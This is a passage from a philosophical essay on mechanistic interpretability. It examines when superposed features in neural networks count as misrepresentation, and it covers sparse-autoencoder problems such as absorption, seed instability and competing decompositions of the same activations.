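Applying a consumer-function account means working out when acting on the firing helps. Suppose one later component uses reader 1's output and raises the probability of the word "Gate" from 0.1 to 0.5 whenever reader 1 fires. Since the loss is −ln *p*, this lowers the loss by ln 5 = 1.61 if "Gate" comes next. If another word comes next, that word's probability has been multiplied by 0.5/0.9, so the loss rises by ln 1.8 = 0.59. The table compares two kinds of training text. "Gate" always follows property 1 in both, but it follows the pair only in the second.

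| | "Gate" follows only property 1 | "Gate" follows property 1 and the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff when property 1 is present | +1.61 | +1.61 |
| Payoff when 2 and 5 are present without 1 | −0.59 | +1.61 |
| Content of reader 1's firing | Property 1 | Property 1, or else 2 and 5 together |
| Is the firing an error when the pair causes it? | Yes | No |

(The payoff is the amount by which the firing lowers the loss.)

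In the first text, training kept the connection to "Gate" only because of the firings with property 1 present, so a firing on the pair is a false alarm. In the second, the firings on the pair also helped to keep the connection, so the function is disjunctive. This disjunction is less troubling than Fodor's because it comes from the consumer's successes, not from a list of whatever triggers the state. The disjunctive content can also be false, for instance if damage makes reader 1 fire when neither condition holds.

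We could instead give the content in both columns as "'Gate' comes next", which contains no "or". As with the frog, the theory leaves some choice of description, but whichever description we choose, the pair causes an error in the first text and not in the second.

Readers 2 and 5 may also be in error. If later components treat their inactivity as a sign that properties 2 and 5 are absent, the pair produces two more errors, and the payoffs for reader 1 are irrelevant to both.

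### When the pair becomes common

Suppose again that properties 2 and 5 always occur together, but that the frequency of the pair varies. Properties 1, 3 and 4 are each still present on 5 per cent of inputs, "Gate" follows only property 1, and the weights stay fixed.

| Frequency of the pair | Information about property 1 (bits) | Information about the pair (bits) | Firings without property 1 | Net payoff per 10,000 inputs |
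|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 16% | +677 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 49% | +478 |
| 10% | 0.12 | 0.28 | 65% | +230 |
| 20% | 0.09 | 0.45 | 79% | −266 |

On the co-variation account, the content switches from property 1 to the pair as soon as the pair becomes more common. On the consumer account, it doesn't switch, because each kind of firing helps or harms as much as before and, as with the vervets' eagle calls, only the correct ones help. Frequency does affect whether the connection is worth keeping. Once the pair occurs on more than about 15 per cent of inputs, the errors do more harm than the correct firings do good, and further training would weaken the connection or change the reader.

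However, training also adjusts the consumer, and a consumer that outputs probabilities can split them between two predictions. Suppose the word "Park" always follows the pair when property 1 is absent. If the pair occurs on 10 per cent of inputs, the best response to reader 1's firing is to give "Gate" a probability of about 0.35 and "Park" about 0.65. The firing is then useful in both cases, and its function has become disjunctive because the pair became common. So the consumer verdict is independent of frequency only when the consumer is held fixed. During training, frequency helps determine what the consumer does, and therefore what must be true for it to succeed.

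Some hedging would improve predictions even if all five properties were independent and equally rare. The best probability for "Park" after a firing would be about 0.045, small but nearly 20 times the word's overall frequency. We can therefore assign the content "property 1" alone only if the consumer is too simple to exploit the rarer case.

### What the vector carries and what a reader extracts

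On a co-variation account, there is a good case that the vector represents the pair correctly. Of the 32 patterns of properties, only "2 and 5, and nothing else" produces the vector (0.618, 0). The vector therefore makes that pattern certain, which meets even Dretske's strict definition of carrying information. The network could also be extended to use this information. Neuron A is at 1 for property 1 alone and at 0.618 for the pair, and only the pair puts it between 0.52 and 0.72. A single ReLU can't pick out a band of values, but a weighted sum of three can, so a small addition to the network would detect this pattern without error.

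The pentagon has no such reader, and the possibility of one may mean little. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) prove that a wide enough layer with random weights allows a linear readout of whether both properties are present, for every pair of its input properties, provided that few are present at once. These readouts are available without any training, and no part of the network need use them. They suggest that this could explain why probes can recover arbitrary logical combinations of properties from language models.

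To say that reader 1 misreads the vector, we would also need a rule it was supposed to follow. If training had shaped the earlier layer and a finer reader to use a code in which the vector's length mattered, a reader that ignored length would misread that code. But in the pentagon, the only code in use is the one the five readers apply.

If the properties come in degrees, a weaker property 1 alone can produce the same vector as both properties together, so even a finer reader could not distinguish the two cases. The probability of each case given the vector then depends on how often each occurs, and only a difference in payoffs could make one of them the correct reading.

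### Two consumers of one vector

Suppose the network gains the finer reader, which raises the probability of "Park" while reader 1 still raises the probability of "Gate". Both readers fire when the pair is present, so the same vector leads reader 1 to act as if property 1 were present and the finer reader to act as if it were absent. Several consumers could jointly determine the content of the bridge direction because one condition satisfied them all, but no condition can satisfy both of these readers.

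We could conclude that content is relative to a consumer. The written word "gift" means a present to someone reading English and poison to someone reading German, and we don't need to ask what it means apart from either language. But then "this vector represents property 1" would be incomplete until we said for which consumer.

In this case it seems better to reconsider which state of the layer is the vehicle. Reader 1 responds to any reading above 0.309 along direction 1, while the finer reader responds only to readings between 0.52 and 0.72. These ranges define two different states of the layer, and a single vector can put the layer in both. Each state can then have its own content, one false and the other true, without either content being relative to a consumer.

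That solution isn't available when two uses depend on exactly the same state. In the hedging example, reader 1's firing raises the probability of both "Gate" and "Park", and these two uses never succeed on the same input. We could give the firing a single probabilistic content, such as "property 1 with probability 0.35, otherwise the pair". But like Skyrms's lists of probability changes, this content can't be false on any one input, only badly calibrated over many. If we want individual firings to be capable of error, we have to say that the firing means property 1 for one use and the pair for the other. Researchers could look for such cases by checking whether a direction's later uses lower the loss on different inputs.

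### Polysemantic or mistaken

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between John Wentworth and Steve Petersen, suggests that some apparent polysemanticity may be error. If a network's horse vector is also active for a cow at night, a researcher may conclude that the vector represents both animals, when the network has misrepresented the cow as a horse. Wentworth and Petersen propose distinguishing these cases by asking what training optimised the vector for, in line with Millikan's theory. Wentworth doubts that this is necessarily the right account of function.

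Their suggestion fits reader 1 in the text where "Gate" follows only property 1, because reader 1's response to the pair looks like polysemanticity but raises the loss. It doesn't fit neuron A, which responds to all five properties because the code uses it for all five. Each response helps some reader, so none is a mistake. The vision neuron that responds to animal faces and car bodies may be like neuron A.

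Errors from interference may also be harder to recognise than the error in the horse example. A cow at night looks like a horse, so a researcher who saw both in a list of triggers could guess what had gone wrong. Properties 2 and 5 need not resemble property 1, because the error arises only from the way their directions add up. The list of triggers would look like an arbitrary mixture, so a researcher would probably call the reader polysemantic.

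One reader of the dialogue commented that only the predictions drawn from a concept can be right or wrong, not the concept itself. If the horse neuron leads to a prediction that brown fur and black-and-white patches are equally likely, then "horse or cow at night" accurately describes what it means. If it leads to a confident prediction of a horse, and a torch then reveals a cow, the prediction was mistaken. The same distinction separates a consumer that hedges from one that only raises "Gate". The comment is closer to a consumer-function account than it appears, since consumers turn a state into predictions. The two differ on whether past success or present prediction sets the standard.

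Another commenter objected that responding to a cow at night can't be a malfunction if none of our ancestors met one, because nothing selected against the response. But on a consumer-function account, the response counts as a malfunction if such responses played no part in the successes that explain why the detector exists.

Other comments cast doubt on whether we should look for errors in single components at all. Later circuitry may correct a detector's mistakes, so that the model as a whole is not mistaken. Training also may not favour detectors that each respond to one kind of object, since a network could recognise objects perfectly with components that each respond to a mixture such as horses, cows at night and submarines, provided it had enough of them in the right arrangement. In the pentagon, Reader 1's output is 0.691 for property 1 alone and 0.309 for the pair, so a later layer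 could use the size of the output to tell the two apart. The firing on the pair would then do no harm, and the content would belong to the firing together with its strength.

### Tolerating and removing interference

Theoretical work on computation in superposition shows how much interference a network can tolerate. Hänni and colleagues count an on/off property as represented with interference ε if some linear readout is within ε of the property's true value (0 or 1) on every input. If ε is below one half, a threshold at one half always gives the right answer, so the interference is only noise. Elhage and colleagues use a weaker standard that limits the average error, so a code can meet it and still make large errors on rare inputs.

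The pentagon contains both harmless and harmful interference. Reader 1 subtracts the 0.309 that property 2 contributes alone, but not the 0.618 that the pair contributes. On a co-variation account, the 0.309 carries information about property 2, but on a consumer-function account it makes no difference to the content of reader 1's output, because the reader outputs nothing, just as it would if no property were present.

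Small errors can build up when each layer uses the results of the one before. Hänni and colleagues design networks that repeatedly combine pairs of properties with "and", and they note that the interference could grow exponentially with depth. They prevent this by adding an error-correcting layer after each step, which returns the same on/off properties with much less interference. With these layers, a network of width *d* can perform logical computations on roughly *d*^1.5 properties at once, for all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs.

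The construction in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) removes the interference completely. Each of *m* properties gets a random code of ones and zeros across about √*m* · log *m* neurons. If at most two properties are present, the reading for each absent property stays close to 0, and a threshold of one half recovers exactly which properties are present. Computing with the codes adds noise of less than a quarter to each neuron, and a few further ReLU steps remove it.

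A simple correction of this kind is

2 · ReLU(*x* − 0.25) − 2 · ReLU(*x* − 0.75)

which turns any value below 0.25 into 0 and any value above 0.75 into 1. Applied to the pentagon's dot products when properties 2 and 5 are present, it has an unwelcome effect. The readings of 0.191 for properties 2 and 5 become 0. The reading of 0.618 for property 1 becomes 0.736, then 0.972 after a second correction, and 1 after a third. Property 1 alone ends with the same five values, a 1 followed by four zeros. Error correction removes small interference but makes large interference permanent. Before the correction, a finer reader could still have recovered the pair. Afterwards no reader can, and the network has lost the information that would have supported the charge of misreading.

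There is weak evidence that real models correct errors. Hänni and colleagues cite Heimersheim and Mendel (2023), who found plateaus around GPT-2 Small's activation vectors, where small changes to a vector barely affected the model's output.

A layer of *n* neurons can store exponentially many sparse properties along nearly perpendicular directions, but Adler and Shavit also prove that it can compute at most about *n*²/log *n* of them, even if it may be wrong on a fixed share of inputs. For 1,000 neurons, ignoring constant factors, that is about 100,000 properties. On a co-variation account, unlike on a consumer-function account, a layer could therefore have far more contents than the network could compute with. The limit applies to particular logical tasks with on/off properties, so it is only a rough guide to language models.

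### Interference that helps

So far, interference has been useful only by luck, when "Gate" happened to follow the pair as well. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that networks can also learn to use it. They trained small networks to compress and then restore lists of the words that occur in passages of Wikipedia, drawn from a 10,000-word vocabulary. The networks gave overlapping directions to words that tend to occur together, so "December" contributed to the reading for "Christmas".

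Suppose, as an extreme case, that two words always occur together and a single neuron stores both, with a weight of 0.707 for each. When both are present, the neuron's activation is 1.414, and multiplying by 0.707 gives a reading of 1 for each word. Half of each reading comes from the word itself and half from the other. The squared weights add up to 1, compared with 2 if each word had its own neuron. Weight decay favours the smaller total, and Prieto and colleagues found that such arrangements were more common in networks trained with it. The months of the year formed a circle, and words with similar meanings formed clusters, as they do in language models.

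In these networks, training keeps the overlap because it helps, so interference has a function. But "December" is still a cue for the content of the "Christmas" direction rather than part of it, because the network succeeds if it restores "Christmas" exactly when that word was in the passage. Being small and dark is likewise a cue for food on Millikan's account of the frog. If a passage mentions December but not Christmas, and the network restores both, the reading for "Christmas" is false. An interfering condition becomes part of the content only when the consumer succeeds because of that condition, whether or not the usual property is present.

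### Inputs designed to interfere

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it, although a person would classify it as before. Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition could make adversarial examples possible. Ordinary inputs have few properties, so interference stays small, but an attacker can add many overlapping properties at once. Twenty properties at strength 0.1, each with an overlap of 0.2, contribute a total of 0.4, which would be enough to make reader 1 fire.

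Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested this idea in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), using small networks that had to identify which of several classes had the most evidence. They calculated the most effective attack from the overlaps between directions, and a standard search found very similar attacks, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had as many neurons as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. In image classifiers, the overlaps predicted how an attack would affect classes other than the two it targeted, most accurately when the layer before the output was very narrow. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for this vulnerability but not necessary.

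The evidence from larger networks is mixed. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that training small networks to resist attacks reduced their superposition. In ResNet18, a larger image classifier, SAEs reconstructed the activations of attack-resistant versions more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimated the number of properties that networks store from how SAE activity is spread across latents. Training against attacks lowered this number by up to 60 per cent on some ten-class tasks but raised it by up to 100 per cent on some two-class tasks. If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, training against attacks should not have increased it. But the ResNet18 result and these estimates both depend on SAEs,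 so neither measures superposition directly.

The cause of an adversarial example affects whether the resulting activation is an error. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues argued that attacks exploit patterns in images that people overlook but that do predict the correct class. If a direction came to respond to such a pattern because the pattern helped in training, the activation could be correct, and the person's label for the direction would be too narrow. If the attack instead works through interference, the combination of properties that activates the direction never helped the network, and the activation is a mistake on a consumer-function account.

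Ilyas and colleagues supported their view by training new networks on attacked images with the attacker's false labels. These networks classified ordinary images correctly, which suggests that the alterations contained real information about the classes. Gorton and Lewis reply that interference could produce the same result, because an attack activates a mixture of individually useful properties. Each of those activations might then be correct even though together they give a false reading.

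## When several decompositions fit the same activations

We have to say which direction an activation belongs to before we can count it as correct or mistaken. A theory of content could specify what every direction represents without specifying which directions to consider.

In the pentagon, the vector (0.618, 0) equals direction 2 plus direction 5, but it also equals 0.618 times direction 1. Both decompositions are exact, but the first implies that the layer holds properties 2 and 5 at full strength, and the second that it holds property 1 at partial strength. We know that properties 2 and 5 were present only because we built the example, whereas an SAE trained on a language model is fitted to the activations alone.

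### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

Training an SAE means minimising a loss with two terms. Let *x* be an activation vector, *f*ᵢ the activity of latent *i* (never negative), and *d*ᵢ its decoder direction. Leaving out the biases, the standard loss is

|*x* − Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ|² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second penalises activity, with a weight λ that researchers choose. They would prefer to penalise the number of active latents, but this number changes only in jumps, so gradient descent cannot use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why each *d*ᵢ must also have length 1. Otherwise, training could lengthen the directions and shrink the activities, which would lower the penalty without making fewer latents active.

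Suppose an SAE's decoder holds the pentagon's five directions. Rebuilding (0.618, 0) from directions 2 and 5 adds a penalty of 2λ, while rebuilding it from direction 1 adds only 0.618λ. So even with the right dictionary, the objective favours the wrong description of the input.

The sparser description matches what reader 1 does in this case only by luck, because the loss does not depend on the readers. Suppose the properties come in degrees and only property 1 is present, at strength *a*. The best activity for latent 1 is then *a* − λ/2, or zero if that is negative, so the latent is active only when *a* exceeds λ/2. Reader 1 fires when *a* exceeds 0.309. If λ is 0.8 and *a* is 0.35, the reader fires but the latent is inactive. If λ is 0.2 and *a* is 0.2, the latent is active but the reader doesn't fire. The thresholds match only when λ is 0.618, and readers with different thresholds would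 each need a different λ.

Other SAEs replace λ with another choice. A *TopK* SAE keeps the *k* most active latents on each input and sets the rest to zero, so with *k* = 64 it uses at most 64 latents however many properties are present. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) brings the later layers into the objective by training SAEs to preserve the model's output. This makes the objective sensitive to what the network uses, but researchers still have to set the strength of its sparsity penalty.

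### Larger dictionaries

Researchers also choose the size of the dictionary. When Bricken and colleagues enlarged theirs in 2023, a latent for base64 (a way of writing data as letters, digits and symbols) split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text. This *feature splitting* need not be a problem, since digits in base64 are still base64 and both labels can be true of the same input. But a larger dictionary can also lose the general category. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks. No latent then represents punctuation in general, although that may be the category the model uses.

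Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) of any size gives a *canonical* set of units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and made of units that cannot be divided further. They compared eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, and two trained on the larger Gemma 2 2B.

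One experiment tested whether a smaller SAE was complete by adding latents from a larger one and measuring how well the result reconstructed the activations. Latents unlike any in the smaller SAE tended to improve the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE was incomplete. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", which had no counterpart in the SAE with 768. The smaller SAE's error was also higher on inputs where that latent was active (3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere), and this gap was about twice as large as the larger SAE's.

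Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE* on the decoder directions of another SAE to test whether that SAE's latents divide further. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and rebuilt each of the 49,152 directions from about four of them on average. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

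This is good evidence that many latents have recognisable parts, but weaker evidence that they consist only of those parts. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, and much of what distinguishes Einstein from another famous German scientist may lie in the remainder. The meta-SAE also has its own sparsity constraint, so the parts it finds depend on the experimenter's choices too.

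Leask and colleagues explain compound latents with an example of three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, so two are active on a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine, one for each combination, so only one is active. Both SAEs reconstruct every input exactly. If the directions for blue and square are at right angles and have length 1, the larger SAE reduces the sparsity penalty on a blue square from 2λ to 1.414λ.

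A co-variation account gives every latent in both dictionaries a definite content, so it does not help us choose between the six directions and the nine. The latent for blue squares carries full information about whether there is a blue square, and the latent for blue carries full information about whether there is something blue. A consumer-function account might help. If one later neuron responds to blue things of any shape and another to squares of any colour, the network uses the six directions, and the sparser dictionary describes combinations that no consumer responds to as units.

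### The "starts with S" latent

Absorption is an SAE failure that looks like an error by the network. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letters of words and examined existing SAEs for latents that tracked each letter. One latent in an early layer appeared to mean "starts with S". It was active on most such words, but on "short" a latent for that specific word was active instead. The model could still spell "short", and a linear probe found the word's first letter in the model's activations.

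The second latent's direction included some of the "starts with S" direction. Its cosine similarity with the probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. When Chanin and colleagues ablated it, the model's preference for the correct letter fell far more than when they ablated any other latent. When they removed the probe's direction from the latent before ablating it, the ablation no longer had a significant effect. The later layers therefore seem to use the "starts with S" part of the activation vector, whichever latent supplies it.

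Simple arithmetic shows why sparsity causes this. Let *s* and *w* be perpendicular unit vectors, where *s* represents "starts with S" and *w* represents the word "short". If we leave out the direction for the word "sand" itself, the activation vector is *s* for "sand" and *s* + *w* for "short".

| | Activity on "sand" | Activity on "short" | Penalty on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | S latent 1, "short" latent 0 | S latent 1, "short" latent 1 | 2λ |
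| Absorption | S latent 1, "short" latent 0 | S latent 0, "short" latent 1.414 | 1.414λ |

In the second row, the "short" latent's decoder direction is (*s* + *w*)/1.414, so it rebuilds the whole vector on its own. Both solutions reconstruct the activations exactly, but absorption is sparser because "short" never occurs without its first letter. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in an SAE trained on four artificial properties. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside another, the latent for the more general property stopped activating on the combination.

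To stay inactive on "short", the S latent needs an encoder that computes something like the dot product with *s* − *w*, which is 1 for "sand" and 1 − 1 = 0 for "short". Its decoder direction is still *s*, so "the latent's direction" can mean either the encoder direction or the decoder direction, and the two suggest different contents.

A co-variation account faces the same choice here as it did with reader 1, because the latent carries the most information about its exact firing condition, "starts with S but isn't 'short'". *SAEBench* (2025) describes a hypothetical latent that misses an arbitrary 5 per cent of words beginning with S. If 8 per cent of words begin with S, such a latent carries about 0.37 bits about the first letter and 0.39 bits about its exact firing condition. If the exact condition is the content, the latent is correct not to fire on "short", but if we allow only simple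 properties as candidates, the content is "starts with S" and the latent should have fired. The dot product with *s* is 1 for both words, so a co-variation account can assign "starts with S" to the network's own direction without exceptions.

To apply a consumer-function account, we first identify what reads the latent. Only the SAE's decoder does, and it isn't part of Gemma. The latent's inactivity on "short" serves the SAE's task of rebuilding activation vectors, because the other latent supplies the missing part. The inactivity is therefore an error only if we judge it by the researchers' label. The consumers inside Gemma read the activation vector, which contains the information, and the model spells the word correctly.

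The silence is therefore in this case an artefact of the tool. It would reflect how the network works if a later neuron had incoming weights close to *s* − *w* and nothing else used the first letter, since the network would then treat "short" as an exception. The SAE would look the same in both cases, so researchers have to examine the later layers to tell them apart.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it requires the main latent to be completely inactive and a single other latent to dominate. SAEBench reports cases of partial absorption, in which the main latent is weakly active and other latents make up the difference. But any such measure needs a probe to identify the words a latent has missed, so it can find absorption only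 for properties researchers have already thought of.

### Different seeds, different latents

Two SAEs of the same size and sparsity can differ if their weights start from different random values. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one layer of the small model Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the pairs' overall similarity, and counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. They found that 42 per cent of the 32,768 latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

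Even across nine SAEs for the smaller model, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others. Many of these had good descriptions, such as "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", so a latent that makes sense to a reader may still be absent from another run. Paulo and Belrose attribute the variation to the loss function, which has many local minima where training can stop.

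Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report less discouraging results. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and counted how often each latent of one SAE had a close match in the others, comparing only the decoder directions. On average, a latent had a match in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs. Just over half of the latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs, while about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. Training on more data helped at first, but even after 10 billion tokens about 8 per cent of the latents almost never reappeared.

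Stable latents also affect the model's predictions more. Gerasimov and colleagues removed sets of latents from the rebuilt activations, then ran the model on the edited activations. Removing stable latents raised the model's loss much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio they chose because unstable latents are active less often. Unstable latents also tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases or broader meanings. In an SAE trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable. Stability can therefore distinguish trained networks from random ones in cases where scores for descriptions may not, as Heap and colleagues found.

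Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different runs often find the same subspace but choose different directions within it. To test this, they generated artificial data from 100 directions in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. Each direction they found in the crowded plane had only about a 25 per cent chance of reappearing in another run, although the plane was partly reproducible. This more crowded version of the pentagon shows how a run could find the plane without recovering the directions that generated the data.

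It is less clear how much of the instability in GPT-2 this explains. By one measure, the unstable latents occupied about 60 per cent of the available dimensions, compared with about 80 per cent for stable ones. A random vector has, on average, about 60 per cent of its squared length in a subspace that large, so some overlap between runs is expected by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism may not account for every unstable latent.

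The type of SAE also affects stability. The table shows their results for SAEs of the same size on the same layer, with about 60 latents active on each input.

| Type of SAE | Variance explained | Almost never reappear | Almost always reappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (penalty on total activity) | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK (fixed number of active latents) | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| Hierarchical TopK (one dictionary for several values of *k*) | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
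| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The standard SAE is the most stable but reconstructs the activations least accurately. Newer methods are designed to avoid this trade-off. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) attributes part of the inconsistency to the encoder, which computes all the activities in a single step, often with small errors. It instead searches for the best activities for each vector separately, and reports more consistent dictionaries for both vision and language models. Gerasimov and colleagues had some success by building a new dictionary from the latents that recurred across many runs, with almost no loss of accuracy.

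Agreement between runs is necessary for finding a true decomposition, but it isn't sufficient. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines an SAE as identifiable if independent runs with unlimited data would yield nearly the same dictionary and activities, apart from the order and sign of the directions. It treats this as a precondition for recovering true features, since runs that disagree can't all be right. But runs can agree on the same mistake. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in standard SAEs too, and because the training objective rewards absorption, a method that makes runs agree more may produce absorption in more of them.

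### Explanations that pass the same tests

These results concern one family of tools, but other kinds of evidence can also leave the choice open. In statistics, a quantity is *identifiable* if the available evidence would settle its value. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that evidence often narrows the explanations only to a class that no available test can tell apart. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. If sentiment and topic always change together in a researcher's texts, no analysis of those texts will show whether a network stores them separately.

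Méloux and colleagues (2025) looked for such classes in networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They trained the networks on simple logical functions and tried two common strategies. The first was to find a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour and then interpret that part. The second was to start with a possible algorithm and look for activations that carry it out. Neither strategy gave a unique answer. With the first, several parts of a network could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single part could have several interpretations. With the second, several algorithms could fit the same network, and a single algorithm could fit it in several places. A language model has to do far more than compute one logical function, which may rule out many rival explanations, but it also has far more places to look for a match.

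The strategy that starts with an algorithm often uses *causal abstraction*. Researchers propose an algorithm and a map from activation vectors to the values of the algorithm's variables. They then change a variable's value by changing the activations, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map can be any function. In one experiment, they perfectly matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, a task these models cannot perform.

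In the pentagon example, a rival decomposition passes the test. Suppose we replace property 1 with the condition *Q*, "exactly one of properties 1 and 2 is present", and keep the other four properties. The new list contains the same information, because *Q* and property 2 together determine property 1. Every pattern has its own activation vector, except the two that produce (0, 0), so a lookup table can translate vectors into the new variables. If we switch *Q* on or off by moving to the vector for the corresponding pattern, the readers respond exactly as an algorithm with *Q* predicts. By this test, the network represents *Q* as well as it represents property 1.

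Requiring a linear map rules out *Q*. The vectors for property 1 alone and property 2 alone add up to the vector for both plus the vector for neither. Dot products with any fixed vector add up the same way, so they can't be above a threshold for each property alone and at or below it for both and for neither. But we need a reason to require a linear map. A consumer-function account gives one for the pentagon, because the pentagon's readers take dot products, but it wouldn't justify the requirement for two-dimensional codes such as the circle of weekdays. The permitted maps should therefore match what the network's later parts can compute, which may vary from one part of the network to another.

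### Whether one decomposition is correct

Some researchers take these failures as a reason to improve their tools. On this view, a network has one true set of features, and absorption shows only that the sparsity penalty is a poor way to find it. We call absorption a mistake, after all, because we can compare it with a better description of the same activations. In artificial data with known directions, SAEs recover most of those directions under favourable conditions, and newer methods give more consistent results from run to run.

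But the artificial data has a true decomposition because researchers generated it from a list of directions, and a language model's activations weren't produced that way. Barez and colleagues note that the mathematical guarantees for recovering a dictionary usually require its directions to overlap very little, which is unlikely in a language model. They describe recent work that fine-tunes a model together with its SAE to keep the directions nearly at right angles. This makes the decomposition easier to recover, but it changes the network, so it doesn't show that the original network had a unique decomposition.

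*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* questions the assumption of a "One True Decomposition". Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without asking which level is the real one, and a part treated as simple at one level has its own mechanism at the next. The paper recommends that researchers take a similarly pluralist view of networks and judge a decomposition by how well it supports explanation, prediction and control for a given purpose. Leask and colleagues likewise advise choosing an SAE's size to suit the task. One latent is enough for filtering base64 out of a dataset, but explaining how a model continues a base64 string may require three.

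Pluralism seems right for feature splitting, where the coarse and fine labels can both be true, but it works less well when decompositions conflict. Descriptions in terms of cells and organs are compatible because organs consist of cells. But "properties 2 and 5 are present" and "property 1 is present, at strength 0.618" are competing descriptions of the same input, and only one is true. If the researcher's purpose determines which decomposition to use, it also determines whether the layer has misrepresented the input. A pluralist could accept that purpose determines which explanation to use but deny that it determines content. They would then need something other than usefulness to determine content.

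The obvious alternative is to use the network's own weights to choose among decompositions. On a consumer-function account, we can reject a latent for blue squares if every later neuron reads colour and shape separately, and we can reject the gap in the S latent if the later layers read *s*. Stable latents also affect the model's predictions most, which suggests that the better-supported directions tend to be the ones the network uses.

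However, later neurons don't supply a short list of meaningful directions. The last four layers of GPT-2 Small contain 12,288 neurons (3,072 per layer), each of which reads its own mixture of 768 activations. These mixtures also decompose the activations, but may be no easier to interpret than the activations themselves. Suppose one neuron reads *s* + 0.5*w* and another reads *s* − 0.5*w*. Together they use all the information in the plane of *s* and *w*, but neither reads *s* or *w* alone. We could treat the two mixtures as the vehicles, or we could treat *s* and *w* as the vehicles and say that the neurons combine them in different proportions. The second interpretation gains support if earlier layers write along *s* and *w* separately, but the writing weights may be just as mixed as the reading weights. To find a small set of directions behind thousands of mixtures, researchers would probably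 have to prefer sparse or simple descriptions again.

The content may therefore be partly indeterminate. Bergman defended a similar conclusion about the frog, whose history supports several contents for one state. Here the vehicle would be partly indeterminate too. A network might determinately use a plane for a group of properties without there being a fact about which directions in the plane carry them. The degree of indeterminacy could also vary, since some latents reappear in almost every run and others in almost none.

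It is hard to separate indeterminacy in the network from uncertainty in the method. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of latents that almost never reappeared ranged from 0.3 to 9.8 per cent, depending only on the type of SAE. The network was GPT-2 in every case, so these percentages can't all measure how indeterminate its contents are. Evidence about the network itself would have to show that the rival directions fit both the activations and the weights that write and read them.

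Some errors would remain definite even then. If "Gate" follows only property 1, reader 1's firing on properties 2 and 5 makes the network's prediction worse however we divide the vector (0.618, 0). The decomposition affects only where we locate the mistake. If the vector consists of directions 2 and 5, the mistake occurred in reader 1, but if it consists of direction 1, the mistake had already occurred in the layer.
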